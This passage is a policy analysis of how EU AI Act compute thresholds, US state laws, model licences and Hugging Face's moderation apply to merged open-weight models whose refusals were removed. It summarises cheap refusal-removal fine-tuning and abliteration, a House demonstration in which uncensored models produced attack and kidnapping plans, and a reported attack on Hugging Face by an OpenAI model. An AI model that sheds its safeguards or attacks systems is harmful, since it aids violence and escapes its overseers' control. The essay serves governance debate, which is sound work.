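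Because that is hard to judge, the Commission also gives an indicative threshold, under which a modifier counts as a provider if the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original model. A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as additions) for models with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for others.

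The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the one-third figure and adds that modifiers will exceed it only in exceptional circumstances. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission expects more modifiers to exceed the threshold as people use more computation to modify models, and it may change its approach.

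### Why a merge falls far below the threshold

The Commission estimates the computation used to train a large language model as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens (word fragments). A release with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens would have taken about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The table compares that figure with the computation needed for three ways of modifying the model.

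| Step | Computation (FLOP) | Threshold divided by this figure |
|---|---|---|
| Training the release | 7.2 × 10²³ | – |
| One-third threshold | 2.4 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 50,000 |
| Automated search for merge settings | 5.3 × 10¹⁸ | 45,000 |
| Plain average of two parents | 2.4 × 10¹⁰ | 10 trillion |

Averaging two parents takes two multiplications and one addition per weight. The search figure is based on a 45-minute search that Hammoud and colleagues ran on four graphics cards, and assumes the fastest card in the Commission's worked examples running at half its peak speed. Even the lower fixed threshold is more than a trillion times the compute needed for a plain average.

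The person who removed the refusals would not reach the threshold either, because it measures how much training someone did and removing refusals takes very little. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites a team that made Llama 2 comply with nearly every request it had refused, using only 100 hand-picked examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card.

The guidelines complicate this because the Commission counts the computation that trained existing weights towards the cumulative total of a model that combines them, for example by merging. It uses that total to decide whether a model has systemic risk, which it presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP. Two fine-tunes of the release in the table share the same original training, and the guidelines do not specify whether to count it once or twice. If every parent counted in full, a merge of 14 such fine-tunes would pass 10²⁵ FLOP and, absurdly, be classed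 with the most advanced models.

The one-third test has the same ambiguity. The more natural reading counts only the computation the modifier performed. If the second parent's entire training also counted as computation "used for the modification", nearly every merge would exceed the threshold and a hobbyist with a laptop would become a provider. That would conflict with the Commission's stated aim of sparing most people who adapt models.

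The threshold is also only indicative, and the Commission reserves the right to assess individual cases. It could in principle find that a merge had significantly changed a model's systemic risk even though it used little compute. This seems unlikely for the small models that hobbyists usually merge, because the Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. Hobbyists may fall outside the rules anyway, since the rules cover only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether for money or free.

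### What the original developer still has to do

The provider of the release must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the release has a genuinely open licence and no systemic risk, only the copyright policy and the summary are required. These rules do not require the developer of an ordinary 8-billion-weight release to check whether its refusals survive fine-tuning or merging.

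Providers of models with systemic risk must also run adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents for as long as the model is in use. The Commission does not exempt a model from this class because it has safeguards, so a developer cannot avoid these duties by arguing that trained refusals make a powerful model harmless. It justifies the one-third threshold partly by arguing that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. This implies, though the Commission does not say so, that the provider should anticipate smaller ones, and removing refusals is among the most predictable of these.

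Legal duties also depend on who merges the models. If a developer merges versions of its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model at a later stage, and the developer's duties extend to it. If a third party does the same merge, probably nobody has to document the result. A third party that did count as a provider would only have to document the modification, which for a merge means little more than naming the parent models and the recipe. Model cards often omit this information.

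Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to request that they recall a model. In a recall, the developer could remove the release from its own page but couldn't delete merges from other people's accounts. A company that puts a merge into a product becomes responsible for the product under separate rules for AI systems, and it may have to meet those rules without reliable information about the merge.

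### State laws and the House demonstration

American state laws cover much larger models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 140 times the figure for the release in the table. The operations counted include the developer's later fine-tuning and "other material modifications". The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law does not mention merging, and someone who merges two open-weight models has not trained a frontier model in the ordinary sense.

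New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a minimum computing cost of $100 million. The act also covered some models distilled from a frontier model, but the legislators did not mention merging. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

In late April 2026, the University of Nebraska's counterterrorism centre showed members of the House Homeland Security Committee AI models with their refusals removed. Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială poate fi manipulată pentru a planifica atacuri teroriste*, a Romanian report that relays Politico, describes a closed-door session in which members could try the models themselves. When researchers asked for a plan to attack a public celebration in Washington, an ordinary model refused and an abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino,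 asked how someone might kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds.

Members told reporters that the session had made regulation more urgent, according to Anews' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026). Representative Andy Ogles said the material was on "kind of the black market", although WYSU notes that people download such models from Hugging Face, an ordinary public website. The demonstration clearly showed the missing refusals, but the press accounts do not mention merges or report whether anyone checked that the answers would have worked.

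The April session was about how leading models respond to someone who wants help with terrorism, but the federal steps that followed concerned other problems. At a hearing on 4 June, transcribed in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026), Ogles described a joint investigation with the House's China committee into the spread of Chinese AI models. He also welcomed an executive order, signed two days earlier, on classified tests of advanced cyber capabilities and voluntary early access for the government. *Guardrails Under Test*, in Homeland Security News Wire, objects that there seem to be no plans to measure systematically how leading models respond to requests for help with terrorism.

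In July a bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, proposed that leading AI companies build a shutdown switch that the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use. *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) traces the bill to an attack on Hugging Face by an OpenAI model, not to the April demonstration. The switch could stop a model in a company's data centre but not a copy on somebody's laptop.

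### What licences require of a merge

Licences apply more widely than these laws because they cover small models and hobbyists. The MIT licence requires anyone who passes on the model to keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 also requires them to include a copy of the licence and a note in any file they changed. Neither licence restricts what people do with the model, so uncensored descendants are allowed just as medical ones are.

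Company licences impose more conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 3 requires people who distribute a derivative to include the agreement, credit Llama, start the new model's name with "Llama 3" and comply with a list of forbidden uses. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission. Meta's usage policy for Llama 3.2 adds a ban on deliberately removing safety measures, so uncensoring that model breaches the terms even if nobody misuses the result. Distributors of earlier Gemma models have to pass on Google's terms, which don't mention merging but define derivatives broadly enough to include a merged model.

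Someone who uploads a merged model can license their own changes but can't cancel the original developer's terms. An MIT label on a Gemma descendant does not remove Google's conditions, and the next person to merge that model may break them without knowing they exist. A survey of 1.86 million models found this kind of relabelling. It is less clear how far a developer could enforce its conditions, because it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all. If it doesn't, a licence may work only as a contract, which someone who downloaded a mislabelled merge never accepted.

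When the parents carry different terms, the merge has to satisfy all of them. If a Llama fine-tune is merged with a model whose maker allows only non-commercial use, the result must keep Llama's name and stay non-commercial. The terms cannot all be met if one parent has a share-alike licence, which requires descendants to carry the same terms with nothing added, and the other parent's licence requires extra restrictions. The person who made the merge would then need permission from one of the developers before publishing it. Since parents usually come from the same family, most conflicts probably come from terms that fine-tuners added or dropped.

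Licence terms also affect whether a model qualifies for the EU's open-source exemption. The Commission does not count a licence as free and open-source if it limits use to research or caps the number of users, so Llama 3's 700-million-user clause would disqualify it. The Commission does allow proportionate safety restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to the public.

Developers seldom need to go to court if a hub enforces their terms for them, but hubs do not enforce those terms evenly. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* describes models that imitated the Chinese president's voice. A co-founder of Hugging Face removed one of them, citing the terms of the underlying software, which he said ruled out political purposes. Models that imitated Joe Biden's voice stayed online.

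### Hugging Face's policy and what it has removed

The Commission treats the person who uploads a model to a repository as its provider, not the site that hosts it, which makes Hugging Face's own rules important. The *Hugging Face Content Policy* dated 10 April 2025, which ConductAtlas last archived in October 2026, requires uploaders to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that their models could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, though the archive labels this as a duty of Australian users. Hugging Face can remove content and close accounts.

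When users flag a model as high risk, Hugging Face can make it less visible, ask the uploader to make it private, or require visitors to complete a form before downloading it. It lists disabling access last, after these milder steps.

The policy also bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that more than 6,500 models on the site in July were tagged as lacking safeguards. In early October, Hugging Face took down a model whose name advertised offensive hacking. In November, the same uploader still had other models on the site that advertised missing restrictions, and other accounts offered models explicitly for attacks. The company did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and kept the rest.

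Part of the difficulty is the word "designed". An abliterated model refuses less, but its maker may not have intended it for any particular crime. GitHub has a similar rule against projects that encourage people to generate child abuse material, extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. It judges a project in context, including its configuration and marketing (*Synthetic Media and AI Tools*). This test works for a model advertised for ransomware, but a merge described as a storytelling model gives moderators little to judge, even if it answers the same requests. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) consider models among the hardest things platforms have had to moderate, because a model can contain objectionable content and is also an open-ended tool.

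### Should hubs intervene?

A hub can affect the spread of these models because distribution is concentrated. Hugging Face is the main site for them, and in Sokhansanj's survey, models from a small share of its accounts made up most of the recorded downloads. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the models to everyone without restriction is different.

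Refusals also matter more as open models become more capable. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that in a separate test it complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were removed.

The main objection to takedowns is that they come too late. When the image-model site Civitai announced in 2025 that it would ban models of real people, its users organised to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had uploaded the models again to Hugging Face. A takedown without notice might work somewhat better, because people would have less time to make copies, but it would not remove files from private computers. Replacements are also cheap. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites a team that stripped most of the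 safeguards from a 70-billion-weight model for under $200 in 2024, and concludes that controlling distribution can't govern such a decentralised system.

Banning unrestricted models from a hub would also hurt legitimate users, such as security researchers and novelists. The International AI Safety Report, which WYSU quotes, says that hubs can limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes, but that it is hard to distinguish legitimate from malicious uses once the weights are public. The developer of the popular abliteration tool objects that powerful people would keep unrestricted models while everyone else lost them. Such a ban would restrict hobbyists more than governments or large companies, which can make their own unrestricted models.

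*Guardrails Under Test* proposes another option, which is to put duties on companies that run models for customers over the internet. These companies can monitor requests and stop serving a model, which nobody can do with a downloaded copy. However, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large service of this kind, in October 2025. A rule for these services would therefore leave most uncensored models untouched, although it could catch merges whose makers did not disclose a loss of refusals. *Guardrails Under Test* also recommends that, before releasing a model, developers test how easily people can remove its refusals, while they can still decide not to publish it.

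Merges make a removal policy harder to design. If a hub deletes an uncensored model, its merged descendants remain, with whatever loss of safeguards they inherited. Deleting the descendants too would rely on family trees with missing parents, and it would also remove merges in which an intact parent has restored the refusals. A rule based on measured behaviour, such as the refusal test before upload suggested earlier, avoids both problems. It would not stop someone who wants an uncensored model, but it would warn people who don't, and security researchers would keep their access. Deletion makes most sense for the few models whose makers advertise them for attacks, because those descriptions make the intent clear.
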